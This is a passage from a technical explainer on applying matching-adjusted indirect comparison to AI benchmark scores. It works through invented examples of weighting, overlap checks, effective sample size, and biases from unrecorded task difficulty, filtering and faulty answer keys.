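Suppose the developer in the invented example also wants to match programming language. Its set has 400 short Python tasks, 300 short tasks in other languages, 200 long Python tasks and 100 long tasks in other languages. These figures replace the Python shares used earlier. The competitor reports that 60% of its tasks are long and that 50% are in languages other than Python. To compute weights by dividing one share by another, the developer would need to know what share of the competitor's tasks are both long and in a language other than Python, which the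 profile doesn't include.

The developer has to solve for the length and language weights together, because the two characteristics are related in its set and adjusting for one changes the share of the other. Calculating a separate ratio for each characteristic and multiplying them would miss the targets. Long tasks would get a factor of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and other-language tasks a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so a long task in another language would count 2.5 times. If the developer weights all four kinds of task this way, 59% of the weighted set is long and 47% is in other languages, instead of the intended 60% and 50%.

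### The form of the weights

MAIC assumes that each characteristic multiplies an item's weight by a fixed factor. Statisticians write this with logarithms:

log w = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, or equivalently w = exp(a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)

Here x₁ is 0 for a short task and 1 for a long one, x₂ is 0 for a Python task and 1 for a task in another language, and exp(z) means e to the power z. If a₁ were 1, a long task would have e (about 2.7) times the weight of a short task in the same language. Since w is proportional to the odds that an item with these characteristics belongs to the rival set, the formula assumes that the logarithm of those odds changes linearly with each characteristic.

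The developer needs some assumption of this kind because there are four kinds of task, and so four unknown weights, but only three requirements: the weighted set must be 60% long and 50% other-language, and the weights must add up to a chosen total. Many sets of weights meet all three. Cheng, Ayyagari and Signorovitch (2019) note more generally, in *The Statistical Performance of Matching-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons*, that there may be no unique solution without a restriction on the form of the weights, but that this formula has only one.

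Statisticians normally estimate such a formula by *logistic regression*. They would list all 1,500 tasks with their characteristics, mark which set each came from, and fit the coefficients that best predict the set. The developer can't do this because it has no list of the competitor's 500 tasks. Phillippo and colleagues, in their 2016 technical document, identify the crucial gap as the *joint distribution* of the characteristics, meaning how many tasks have each combination of them. An analyst who had that could fit the formula without the individual records.

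### Solving for the coefficients

The team that proposed MAIC in 2010 found a way to manage with the published averages alone. It chose the coefficients that make the weighted averages of the available records equal the published ones, an approach known as the *method of moments*. If xᵢ stands for the characteristics of own item i, m for the published averages, and Σ for a sum over all own items, the requirement is:

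Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ = m, or equivalently Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − m) = 0

This is the balance condition. Items above the published average have to pull exactly as hard as items below it.

The constant a₀ multiplies every weight by the same amount, so it has no effect on the weighted averages and can be left out. Subtracting m from x also rescales every weight equally. The weights can therefore take a simpler form:

wᵢ = exp(a·(xᵢ − m))

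where a·(xᵢ − m) is short for a₁(xᵢ₁ − m₁) + a₂(xᵢ₂ − m₂). The next step is to add these weights up and treat the total as a function of the coefficients:

Q(a) = Σ exp(a·(xᵢ − m))

The slope of Q with respect to the coefficient of characteristic k is:

Σ (xᵢₖ − mₖ) exp(a·(xᵢ − m))

The slope of Q with respect to each coefficient is the left-hand side of the balance condition for the corresponding characteristic. At the lowest point of Q every slope is zero, so the coefficients that minimise Q are the ones that balance the items.

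*Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* explains that Q is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with only one lowest point. A standard optimisation program can therefore find that point from any reasonable starting point. This can go wrong if the developer has included a redundant characteristic, such as the share of short tasks as well as the share of long ones, or if no mix of the developer's own items can match the profile.

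Matching on length alone gives an easy check. The 700 short tasks have x − m = −0.6 and the 300 long ones have x − m = 0.4, so:

Q(a) = 700 exp(−0.6a) + 300 exp(0.4a)

This sum falls from 1,000 at a = 0 to 825 at a = 1.25, then rises to 878 at a = 2. The slope is zero when 420 exp(−0.6a) = 120 exp(0.4a), which gives exp(a) = 3.5. A long task should therefore weigh 3.5 times as much as a short one, as in the hand calculation.

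### The calculation step by step

1. **Code the characteristics as numbers.** Use 1 and 0 for yes and no. For a characteristic with several categories, such as subject, make a yes-or-no column for every category except one.
2. **Subtract the published averages.** In the example, subtract 0.6 from the column for length and 0.5 from the column for language.
3. **Minimise Q.** Start with all coefficients at zero and let an optimisation program find the lowest point.
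4. **Calculate each item's weight** as exp(a·(x − m)). Then multiply all the weights by one constant so that they add up to the number of own items, which makes them easier to read.
5. **Check the balance.** The weighted averages should equal the published ones. If they don't, the program has not found a solution.
6. **Calculate the weighted score** from the item-level results.

The calculation doesn't use the model's results until step 6, so a developer can publish the weights and its list of characteristics before running the model.

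In the invented example, Newton's method, a common optimisation procedure, converges in only a few rounds. The coefficients for length and language both start at 0, move to 0.99 and 0.36, then to 1.29 and 0.53, and settle at about 1.31 and 0.53. Being long therefore multiplies a task's weight by 3.69, and being in another language multiplies it by 1.70.

| Invented example | Own tasks | Solve rate | Weight per task | Tasks after weighting | Solved after weighting |
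|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Python | 400 | 93% | 0.44 | 176 | 163 |
| Short, other language | 300 | 86% | 0.75 | 224 | 193 |
| Long, Python | 200 | 60% | 1.62 | 324 | 195 |
| Long, other language | 100 | 30% | 2.76 | 276 | 83 |
| Total | 1,000 | 78% | | 1,000 | 634 |

After weighting, 600 of the 1,000 tasks are long and 500 are in other languages, which matches the profile. The adjusted score is 63.4%, down from 66% when the developer matched length alone, and the lead over the rival model shrinks from 4 points to 1.4.

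A developer without optimisation software could get the same weights in a spreadsheet. It would scale the weights of the short and long tasks so that each group has the right share of the total, then do the same for the Python and other-language tasks, and repeat both steps until the weights stop changing. Survey researchers call this *raking*.

### What the published totals leave open

The weighted set has the right shares of long tasks and other-language tasks, but the association between length and language comes from the developer's own set. In that set, the odds that a task is in another language are 300 to 400 for short tasks and 100 to 200 for long ones, so the odds for long tasks are two thirds of those for short tasks. The weights multiply both odds by 1.70, which leaves that ratio unchanged.

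The competitor's tasks may combine differently. Perhaps its short tasks are Python scripts and its long ones are mostly repairs to large programs in C++. The published totals allow anything from 10% to 50% of its tasks to be both long and in another language, and the own model's adjusted score depends on where in that range the true figure lies:

| Rival tasks that are long and in another language (invented) | Short, Python | Short, other language | Long, Python | Adjusted score | Lead over rival |
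|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 67.4% | 5.4 points |
| 27.6% (the MAIC weights) | 17.6% | 22.4% | 32.4% | 63.4% | 1.4 points |
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 60.5% | −1.5 points |
| 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% | 58.2% | −3.8 points |

In every row, 60% of the tasks are long and 50% are in another language. The rival model scored 62%, so the developer's model is ahead if fewer than about a third of the rival's tasks are both long and in another language, and behind if more are. The 1.4-point lead depends on an assumption that nothing in the profile supports.

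The score varies this much because moving from Python to another language lowers the solve rate of the developer's model by 7 points on short tasks but by 30 points on long ones. Because of this 23-point difference, each additional percentage point of long, non-Python tasks in the competitor's set lowers the adjusted score by 0.23 points. If the drop were 7 points for both lengths, every row of the table would have the same score.

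This is an example of what *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* calls "linear double robustness". Given enough items and no hidden differences, MAIC approaches the right answer if either the log odds of belonging to the rival set follow the straight-line formula or the chance that the developer's own model succeeds is a straight-line function of the matched characteristics. The developer can partly check the second condition by comparing solve rates across combinations, as in the example, but can't check the first from two published totals.

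The same paper proposes adding a statistical model of the outcomes, which gives the analyst another chance of being right. But if the rival has published only summaries, the analyst must first simulate its records by assuming a joint distribution. In the invented example, even a model that reproduced all four solve rates would give a score anywhere between 58.2% and 67.4%, depending on the joint distribution the developer assumed.

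A better solution is for the competitor to publish a cross-table with the number of tasks for each combination of characteristics. In the example, this adds only one new fact to the profile, the share of tasks that are both long and in another language. If that share were 40%, the developer could use simple division again. Its long, other-language tasks would each count 0.4/0.1 = 4 times, its long Python tasks once, its short Python tasks 0.75 times and its short other-language tasks 0.33 times. Equivalently, the developer could add "long and in another language" as a third characteristic and rerun the six steps.

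A full cross-table becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. Phillippo and colleagues warn that dividing shares produces inflated weights for groups with few members in the analyst's own data, and infinite weights for groups with none. The developer could instead ask only about pairs of characteristics whose combination matters in its own results.

If the competitor won't provide even that, the developer should report the range alongside the MAIC estimate. With only a few characteristics, the developer can list the extreme combinations by hand, as above. With more, it can use *linear programming*, a standard technique for finding the largest and smallest values of a total under constraints. Here the total is the model's score, calculated from its solve rate for each kind of item, and the constraints are the published shares.

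Medical users of MAIC have the same problem, since trial reports usually give averages for each patient characteristic but not the correlations between them. Phillippo and colleagues describe either assuming that the correlations don't affect outcomes or borrowing them from the trial with full records. Their technical document lists the size of the resulting error as a question for further research.

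### Entropy balancing

Some software and papers use the name *entropy balancing* for these weights. Many sets of weights could match the published averages, and entropy balancing picks the set closest to equal weights. It measures closeness by the sum of wᵢ log(n wᵢ), where n is the number of own items and the weights add up to 1. This sum is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more unequal.

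Uneven weights make an estimate less precise, so keeping them close to equal looks like an advantage. Phillippo and colleagues wrote in both their 2016 document and their 2017 article that entropy balancing should reduce bias as much as MAIC does, with an equal or smaller standard error (the usual measure of chance variation in an estimate). An analyst who read either could reasonably have concluded that entropy balancing was better than ordinary MAIC.

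Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2020) proved in *Equivalence of entropy balancing and the method of moments* that the two methods give the same weights, apart from rounding errors in the software. The coefficients for entropy balancing minimise log(Q(a)/n), which equals log Q(a) − log n. Because log n is constant and the logarithm is an increasing function, the same coefficients also minimise Q(a), which is what the method of moments minimises. This equivalence explains why several earlier simulation studies had found no difference between the methods.

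Switching to entropy balancing will not narrow a developer's margin of error, because standard MAIC weights are already as close to equal as possible when measured by entropy. These weights don't necessarily give the smallest possible standard error, since entropy is only one measure of unevenness. The 2020 paper leaves open whether another measure would give more precise results.

The entropy version can still be useful in practice, because the logarithm of Q may be easier for a computer to work with and because the method can start from unequal *base weights* and stay as close to them as possible. For example, if a benchmark contains ten versions of the same question with different numbers, the developer could start each version at a tenth of the normal weight, so that together they count as one question, and then match the profile. Each final weight would be the base weight times exp(a·(x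 − m)). The paper includes R code for this variant and suggests base weights for medical purposes, but cautions that nobody yet knows how well they work when the final weights end up far from them.

### Matching the spread as well as the average

For a yes-or-no characteristic, the average is the share of items that have it, so matching the average matches the whole distribution of that characteristic on its own. A numerical characteristic such as human completion time can have the same average in two sets of items but different distributions, so matching the share of items in each of several time bands is better if the competitor publishes those shares.

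Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks that take a person 10 minutes, 80% of those that take 60 minutes and 35% of those that take 110 minutes. A rival set with an average time of 60 minutes could consist entirely of 60-minute tasks, on which the model would score 80%, or be split evenly between 10-minute and 110-minute tasks, on which it would score 65%. Reweighting to match only the average time would not distinguish between these sets.

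If the competitor also publishes the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, the developer can match that too. It adds a column containing the square of each item's time and matches the average of that column as if it were another characteristic. The target comes from the identity:

average of x² = (average of x)² + (standard deviation of x)²

In the set of only 60-minute tasks, the standard deviation is 0 and the target is 60² = 3,600. In the half-and-half set, the standard deviation is 50 minutes and the target is 3,600 + 2,500 = 6,100. Because there are only three possible times, the average and standard deviation together determine the share of tasks at each time, so the developer would get the right score for either set. With more than three possible times, the average and standard deviation would not be enough to determine those shares.

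Cheng and colleagues point out that squared terms involve the same trade-off between bias and precision as extra characteristics. Each added requirement also makes it more likely that no set of positive weights can meet all the requirements.

The developer's results for its own model can help it decide whether to match only the average human time or also the spread. If the model's solve rate falls steadily with human time, matching the average may be enough. If the solve rate stays high up to an hour and then drops sharply, the developer should also match the spread, even if this makes the estimate less precise. The developer should make this decision using an earlier model's results or report the score both ways.

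### Other forms of weight, and a test of fit

In standard MAIC, the published figures also determine the formula for the weights. If the profile gives averages for length and language, log w contains only a term for each. The method in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) lets the analyst propose another formula, such as one with a combined effect of length and language, and then finds the coefficients that best fit the published figures. It also allows for chance error in those figures, which matters if the rival items are a sample from a larger pool.

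The formula can't have more coefficients than there are requirements to meet, counting each published figure and the requirement on the total weight. If it has fewer, the coefficients can't force every weighted average to match, so a large mismatch is evidence that the formula is wrong. A test compares the mismatch with a chi-squared distribution, which describes how large it would tend to be by chance. Standard MAIC has as many coefficients as requirements, so its perfect balance is no evidence that its formula is right.

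The researchers tested both approaches in simulations, including some with yes-or-no outcomes like benchmark items. When the two populations differed in how a pair of characteristics combined, the unadjusted average was off by 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Entropy balancing (MAIC) reduced the error to between 1.4 and 1.9 points, and larger samples did not reduce it further. MAIC's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 76% to 90% of runs. The new method's average error was at most 0.1 points, and its intervals contained the true value in close to 95% of runs, but its estimates varied more between runs.

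In those simulations the researchers gave the new method the correct formula. When they gave it a wrong one, its bias was similar to that of entropy balancing.

They also tried it on real data, using the records of 3,140 higher-income breast cancer patients in the United States to predict deaths over two years among 1,395 lower-income patients. They knew the true death rates in the second group, so they could check the predictions. Entropy balancing on six characteristics, plus the spread of tumour size, came closer to the true rates than the unadjusted figures did, but left a visible gap. They then tried three formulas, each with a different combined effect. The test rejected two of them (p < 0.01) but not the one that combined tumour size with age (p = 0.26), whose predictions were close to the true rates. This is encouraging, but it is only one dataset, and the test had only one spare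 requirement to work with.

A short benchmark profile gives the test too little information to distinguish between weighting formulas. In the invented example, the weights must match the two published shares and the total weight. Standard MAIC has three coefficients, so it can meet these three requirements exactly. The developer could replace the language term with a term for tasks that are both long and in another language, which would mean assuming that the language mix of short tasks is the same in both sets. That formula also has three coefficients and matches the profile exactly, but it gives the developer's model 62.1% instead of 63.4%, and a lead of 0.1 points instead of 1.4. The developer would need at least one more figure from the competitor to tell the two formulas apart.

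## Checking that the two item sets overlap

Reweighting changes how much each of the developer's items counts, but it can't add kinds of items that the developer's set lacks. MAIC therefore requires *overlap*, also called positivity, which means that every kind of item in the rival's set must also occur in the developer's set.

The rival set doesn't need to contain every kind of item in the developer's set. Each weight is the odds that an item belongs to the rival set rather than the developer's, so the developer's items of a kind that the rival set lacks get a weight of zero. Cheng and colleagues note that an analyst can exclude such cases. If the developer's set lacks a kind of item that the rival set contains, the weight would have to be infinite, and there would be no item to apply it to.

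Overlap can fail by design or by chance, as *Can We Trust PAICs in Rare Diseases?* (Parkitny, Aballéa and colleagues, 2026) explains for small drug trials. One trial's entry rules may exclude patients whom the other admits, just as a developer may leave out very long tasks because they cost too much to run. A small set can also miss a kind of item by chance. If 5% of tasks involve databases, a random sample of 34 tasks has about a 17% chance of including no database tasks.

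### When no weights can match the profile

Suppose the competitor in the invented example publishes a more detailed profile, in which 40% of its tasks take a person under two hours, 40% take two to eight hours and 20% take over eight. None of the developer's 1,000 tasks takes over eight hours, so reweighting them cannot raise the share of such tasks above 0%.

The optimisation program may not report this problem. In the column for "over eight hours", each of the developer's own tasks has x − m = 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the new coefficient a multiplies every weight by exp(−0.2a). Q keeps falling as a grows and has no minimum, so the program raises a until it reaches its iteration limit or Q is so flat that it reports success. The extra factor is the same for every task, so it cancels out of the score. The developer gets 66%, the same as from matching length alone, and only the balance check reveals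 the problem.

The developer can only calculate a range for its model's score on the rival's mix. The model solves 90% of the short tasks and 50% of the long ones, so these two groups contribute 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 56 points. The tasks over eight hours could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points. The model's score is therefore between 56% and 76%, or from 6 points below the rival's 62% to 14 points above it.

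The developer's model leads only if it would solve more than 30% of the tasks that take over eight hours. It solves 60% of tasks that take two to four hours and 30% of longer ones, so it is probably behind. The 66% figure assumed that it would solve half of the tasks over eight hours.

Checking each characteristic separately can miss failures that involve a combination of them. Suppose the developer's set has many long tasks and many in languages other than Python, but none that are both. If 60% of the competitor's tasks are long and 50% are in other languages, at least 10% must be both, so again no weights can match the profile.

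Glimm and Yau (2021), in *Geometric approaches to assessing the numerical feasibility for conducting matching-adjusted indirect comparisons*, built an example of this kind with two numerical characteristics. The published averages, 6.5 and 7.7, were each well within the range of the individual records, but no weighting of those records could produce both at once. A standard optimisation program still returned an answer, which put almost all the weight on one record and gave weighted averages of 5.7 and 7.4. Running the program for longer could give a different answer.

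Their solution is to check whether any suitable weights exist before looking for the MAIC ones. Linear programming can do this by searching for weights that are never negative, add up to 1 and reproduce every published average. It either finds a set or shows that none exists. In one of their analyses of real trial data, with nine yes-or-no characteristics and between 100 and 200 patients, such weights existed. In a subgroup analysis with eight characteristics, they didn't, but the ordinary program still eventually reported success, although some of the averages had moved away from their targets.

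### When matched averages hide the gap

Finding weights proves only that the developer's items can reproduce the competitor's published figures, not that the two item sets overlap. If the competitor had said only that 60% of its tasks were long, the developer would have matched that share exactly without learning that a third of those long tasks took over eight hours.

Averages of numerical characteristics can hide just as much. Suppose 80% of the rival's tasks take one hour and 20% take eleven, for an average of three hours. A developer whose tasks all take under eight hours can match that average by giving more weight to its longer tasks. Every check will pass, even though the developer has no tasks like the eleven-hour ones that make up a fifth of the rival's set.

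In this case, publishing either the standard deviation of task lengths or the length of the longest task would expose the gap. The rival's standard deviation is four hours, but tasks between zero and eight hours long with an average of three can't have a standard deviation above 3.9, so no weights could match both figures.

### Effective sample size

A near failure is more common than a complete one, and the program will find weights without difficulty. The usual warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision:

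effective sample size = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the actual number of items. In the invented example, matching on length gives 700 tasks a weight of 0.57 and 300 tasks a weight of 2. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,429, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,429 = 700. Matching on programming language as well lowers it to 653.

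Suppose that 10 (1%) of the developer's 1,000 tasks take over eight hours, compared with 20% of the rival's. For simplicity, the developer matches only this characteristic. Each of the ten long tasks gets a weight of 0.2/0.01 = 20, the other 990 get 0.81 each, and the effective sample size falls to about 215.

The formula is approximate. Phillippo and colleagues point out that it is accurate if the weights are fixed and known, or if they are unrelated to the outcome. Neither is true in MAIC, which estimates the weights from the data and often gives the most weight to cases with unusual outcomes. Phillippo and colleagues expect the formula to give too low a figure, but it can err either way. The estimate would be about as precise as one from 300 equally weighted tasks if the model solved two of the ten heavily weighted tasks, and as one from about 180 if it solved five.

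Parkitny and colleagues report that MAIC estimates are prone to bias when the effective sample size is below 30. But a larger effective sample size doesn't prove that the comparison is good. In the complete failure above, the formula gives 700 because the program spreads the weight as if the tasks over eight hours didn't exist.

### Which items carry the weight

Ten tasks determine a fifth of the score, so each one moves the result by 2 points, even though the effective sample size of 215 seems adequate. A model that generally solves 30% of such tasks would solve between one and five of a random ten about 92% of the time. The difference between solving one and solving five is 8 points, twice the lead in the original example.

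The developer should therefore list its items from the largest weight to the smallest and read those at the top. A faulty automatic test affects the score much more in a task with a weight of 20 than in one with a weight of 0.81. If several of the ten tasks are variations on one problem, the score depends on even fewer independent results than it seems to.

Glimm and Yau show that MAIC weights keep rising in one direction, so the largest weights go to cases at the edge of the data, which are not always the ones most like the rival's average. If the developer has to raise its average task length to three hours, its longest task gets the most weight, even if other tasks take exactly three hours.

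Another useful check is to recalculate the weights and score, leaving out each of the heaviest items in turn. Suppose the model solved three of the ten. Leaving out one it solved lowers the score by 1.6 points, and leaving out one it failed raises it by 0.7. Leaving out all ten brings back the complete failure of overlap, with its 20-point range.

### Why matching less sometimes did better

Poor overlap also affects how closely a developer should try to match the rival set. *Assessing the Impact of Covariate Distribution and Positivity Violation* compared MAIC matching averages only, MAIC matching averages and variances (a measure of spread), and ordinary weighting with the full records of both trials. The researchers simulated eight scenarios 2,000 times each, with 250 patients per treatment in each trial. Two patient characteristics followed a bell curve, a skewed distribution or one of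 two distributions with two peaks, each with either good or poor overlap.

With good overlap, all three approaches gave unbiased or very nearly unbiased estimates. With poor overlap, both forms of MAIC remained unbiased for the bell curve and the skewed distribution, while weighting with full records was biased. For the two-peaked distributions, both forms of MAIC were again less biased than weighting with full records. Only the approach that matched just the averages had confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should.

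In one two-peaked scenario with poor overlap, matching variances as well produced no proper solution or absurd estimates in 294 of the 2,000 runs when there was no common comparator, and in 73 when there was one.

Matching only the averages gives better answers than matching on more information because it keeps the weights steadier. With full records, the analyst can match the other trial's whole distribution, including regions where the first trial has hardly any patients, and those few patients then get enormous weights. Matching variances has the same effect to a lesser degree.

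The simulation was favourable to matching only the averages, though, because the outcome changed linearly with each characteristic. This approach is riskier for a model whose solve rate drops sharply beyond some task length. The failed runs are also partly useful as a warning, because a developer that can't match the rival's spread learns that its own items may not cover the rival's.

### Remedies and what they cost

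The possible remedies give very different results in the near failure. For the table, we assume that the model solves 30% of all tasks longer than eight hours, including any new ones.

| Invented example | Weighted share over eight hours | Effective sample size | Effect of one such task | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 20% | 215 | 2 points | 69% |
| Drop the characteristic | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 78% |
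| Cap weights at 5 | 6% | 806 | 0.6 points | 76% |
| Add 40 tasks over eight hours | 20% | 691 | 0.4 points | 69% |

**Dropping a characteristic** never lowers the effective sample size, as Glimm and Yau note, so a developer can raise this figure by matching on fewer characteristics. Here, dropping the characteristic restores the effective sample size to the full 1,000 tasks but undoes the adjustment. Parkitny and colleagues argue that a low effective sample size doesn't justify leaving out a characteristic that affects outcomes, because the resulting bias outweighs the gain in precision even when overlap is poor. A milder remedy is to merge neighbouring categories, such as four to eight hours and over eight hours, which assumes that the model does equally well on both.

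**Capping the weights**, also called trimming or truncation, limits the influence of a few items, but the weighted set then no longer matches the profile. In the example, the cap nearly quadruples the effective sample size. It also raises the model's score by 7 points, but only because very long tasks now make up 6% of the weighted set instead of 20%. A developer that caps its weights should publish the resulting shares.

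Other weighting formulas can sometimes give steadier weights that still match the profile. Parkitny and colleagues describe one that maximises the effective sample size, but caution that this doesn't guarantee less bias. It wouldn't help here, because the ten tasks must together carry 20% of the weight and already share it equally. Weights that favour the kinds of item both sets share would avoid the problem, but only by changing which set of items the result describes.

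When the overlap check fails completely, restricting the claim to tasks under eight hours works only if the competitor publishes a separate score for the shared kinds of item. The developer's model would score 56/80 = 70% on the rival's mix of those tasks, but the rival's 62% also includes longer tasks, which only the competitor can remove. On the tasks under eight hours alone, the rival model may have scored anything from 52.5% to 77.5%.

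**Collecting more items** is the only remedy in the table that improves precision without changing the question. It is also much easier for an AI developer than for a drug company, which can't usually reopen a finished trial. The developer knows which kind of task it lacks, and adding 40 of them would raise the effective sample size from 215 to 691. Making them would take at least 320 hours in total, even if only one person completed each task. The developer should also set in advance the rules for choosing new tasks, as with the list of characteristics.

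A developer that can't get more items may want to predict the missing results with a regression, a formula fitted to its model's results on the items it has. In simulations, *Parametric G‐computation for compatible indirect treatment comparisons with limited individual patient data* found these predictions more precise than MAIC, especially with poor overlap and small samples. *Regression augmented weighting adjustment for indirect comparisons in health decision modelling* reports that unstable estimates could make standard MAIC "almost unusable" even with the right formula for the weights. Combining the weights with a regression gave better results.

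Where items are missing, however, the estimate is precise only because it assumes that the fitted pattern continues. If the model's solve rate fell to 10% on tasks over eight hours, its score would be 58%, 4 points behind the rival, but if the rate levelled off at 30%, the two models would tie. Results on shorter tasks can't show which would happen.

### Benchmarks built to be harder

The two item sets are likely not to overlap enough when one benchmark was designed as a harder successor to the other. Suppose the developer has results only on an older benchmark with no tasks over eight hours, and the competitor reports a score on a new one where 70% of tasks are that long. The developer's score on the new benchmark is then uncertain by 70 percentage points, because its model might solve all of the long tasks or none of them. Capping weights can't help because the older set has no long tasks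 to weight, and restricting the claim to shorter tasks would cover only 30% of the new benchmark. A regression on task length is especially unreliable if the model solves nearly everything in the old set, because the results then show no decline in success to extrapolate. The developer needs to test its model on new, harder tasks to make the comparison.

The opposite case, where the developer's own set is the harder one, is easier to fix. That set may have too few easy tasks to match an older rival set. If short tasks make up 2% of the developer's set and 40% of the rival's, each would get a weight of 20, as in the near failure. But short tasks take little time to write and run, so the developer can add more. If the model solves almost all of them, even a modest number is enough to estimate its solve rate closely.

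Some benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, are harder in a way that no profile records. An ordinary set of conversations could cover every topic on OpenAI's list, in any proportion, and still include few cases as difficult as OpenAI's.

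## Looking for differences in difficulty that nobody recorded

MAIC assumes that, among items with the same recorded characteristics, the developer's model would do equally well on either set. In the invented example, it would solve 90% of the competitor's short tasks and 50% of the long ones, as it did in the developer's set. If the competitor's tasks are harder in some way that the profile leaves out, the adjusted score will be too high, and neither the balance check nor the effective sample size will reveal the error.

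Health researchers call this assumption *conditional constancy of absolute effects*. "Absolute" refers to the success rate itself, rather than an advantage over a common comparator. "Conditional" means that the rate must be the same only among cases with the same characteristics. Phillippo and colleagues say it is widely accepted that this assumption is very hard to meet. Medical researchers often rely on it anyway. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* reports that recent reviews found more indirect comparisons without a common comparator than with one.

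Like the rule for choosing characteristics, the assumption concerns only the developer's own model, as Cheng and colleagues show formally.

### The size of the error

Suppose some of the tasks in the invented example have vague instructions, and neither side recorded which ones. Real benchmarks contain such tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one whose automatic tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a model can fix the problem correctly and still fail.

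Let s be the model's solve rate on clear tasks, given the rival's mix of short and long ones, and let d be the change when the instructions are vague. The shares of vague tasks in the two sets, after weighting, are p(own) and p(rival). Then:

adjusted score = s + d × p(own)

true score on the rival items = s + d × p(rival)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the error:

true score − adjusted score = d × (p(rival) − p(own))

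Suppose vague instructions lower the model's success rate by 40 points, and they occur in 10% of the developer's tasks and 30% of the rival's, regardless of task length. The model's score on the rival's tasks would then differ from the reweighted estimate by −40 × (0.30 − 0.10) = −8 points. It would score 58% instead of the estimated 66%, and would trail the rival by 4 points instead of leading by 4.

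*Quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in unanchored population-adjusted indirect comparisons* (Ren, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar product for comparisons that adjust by regression, but uses the difference in frequency between cases with the same recorded characteristics. If vague instructions were more common among long tasks, for instance, giving long tasks more weight would already have raised the share of vaguely worded tasks in the developer's set above 10%, and the remaining error would be smaller.

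The formula also gives the *tipping point*, the smallest hidden difference that would erase the 4-point lead. The lead disappears when a property's effect on success, multiplied by the difference in its frequency between the two sets, reaches 4 points. A property that lowers success by 40 points would erase the lead if it were 10 percentage points more common in the rival set, and one that lowers success by 20 points would have to be 20 percentage points more common. A property that lowers success by less than 4 points can't erase the lead, even if every rival item has it and none of the developer's do.

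The tipping point is easier to judge when compared with a difference that the developer recorded. Long tasks lower the model's solve rate by 40 percentage points and are 30 percentage points more common in the rival set, so matching on length lowered the model's score by 12 points. An unrecorded difference that lowered the score by a third as much would erase the lead.

The developer can estimate the effect of vague instructions by asking reviewers to label its own tasks. The reviewers should not see the results first, because they may be more inclined to call a task vague if the model failed it. Only the share in the rival set then remains unknown, and the developer can publish the score for a range of values:

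| Rival tasks with vague instructions (invented) | Adjusted score | Lead over rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 8 points |
| 10% (same as own set) | 66% | 4 points |
| 20% | 62% | 0 points |
| 30% | 58% | −4 points |
| 50% | 50% | −12 points |

With 100 vague tasks and 900 clear ones, a measured effect of 40 points could be off by about 10 either way. Vague instructions would then have to be somewhere between 8 and 13 percentage points more common in the rival set to erase the lead.

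### Filters and reviewers

Hidden differences often come from how developers select items, and many remove those that existing models usually answer correctly. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, researchers generated 2,200 candidate questions and tested four models on them. They used the 1,013 questions that at most two of the models answered correctly as the main pool for manual review. The four models averaged 36% on that pool, but their average on all the candidates was somewhere between 57% and 71%. A profile of question types would not reveal a drop of that size.

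Researchers filter out easy questions in different ways. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, filtered its multiple-choice questions by dropping only those that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answered correctly. A stronger filter model generally leaves harder questions. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a program that generates research questions, uses the choice of filter model to control difficulty.

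Filtering can also make a set easier. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) kept easy and medium problems only if GPT-5 solved them in a single attempt, and hard ones only if it solved them in at least one of three. The researchers intended the problems for training and warned that, as a benchmark, the filtered set would probably favour GPT-5's model family.

Even with a detailed description of a filter, the developer may not know how it affects a different model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an official exam for judges and removed those that one model could answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, that model scored 20% on the remaining 8,128, which was below chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 52%. Two competitors could both report that they had removed guessable questions and still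 have sets that differ greatly in how guessable they are for the developer's model.

A developer with results for several models can look for such effects by comparing models related to the filter with unrelated ones. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test of medical safety, compared 15 models from the families used for filtering with three general-purpose models from other families.

Filters applied to the same benchmark can have opposite effects on its difficulty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the kinds of question that its developers removed from a dataset used to train a model to search the web. If a competitor filtered a benchmark in the same way, removing questions that a model could answer from memory would make it harder, while removing those with wrong reference answers or inaccessible sources would make it easier. Readers could not work out the net effect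 from the list of filters alone, so the competitor would also need to publish how many questions each filter removed.

A competitor with stricter reviewers could also select an easier set of problems from the same source, with the same languages and subjects. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 software problems and keeping 500. It later had at least six engineers audit each of 138 problems from the 500 that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. That rate doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that were hard for a model, but it means that at least 16% of the 500 were faulty.

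### Wrong and outdated answers

When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. The share of wrong official answers can differ greatly even between two exams on the same subject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed the questions that at most one model answered correctly. It found two wrong official answers among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none among the 40 of an introductory college exam. A model that knew every answer would have scored 92% on the first exam and 100% on the second.

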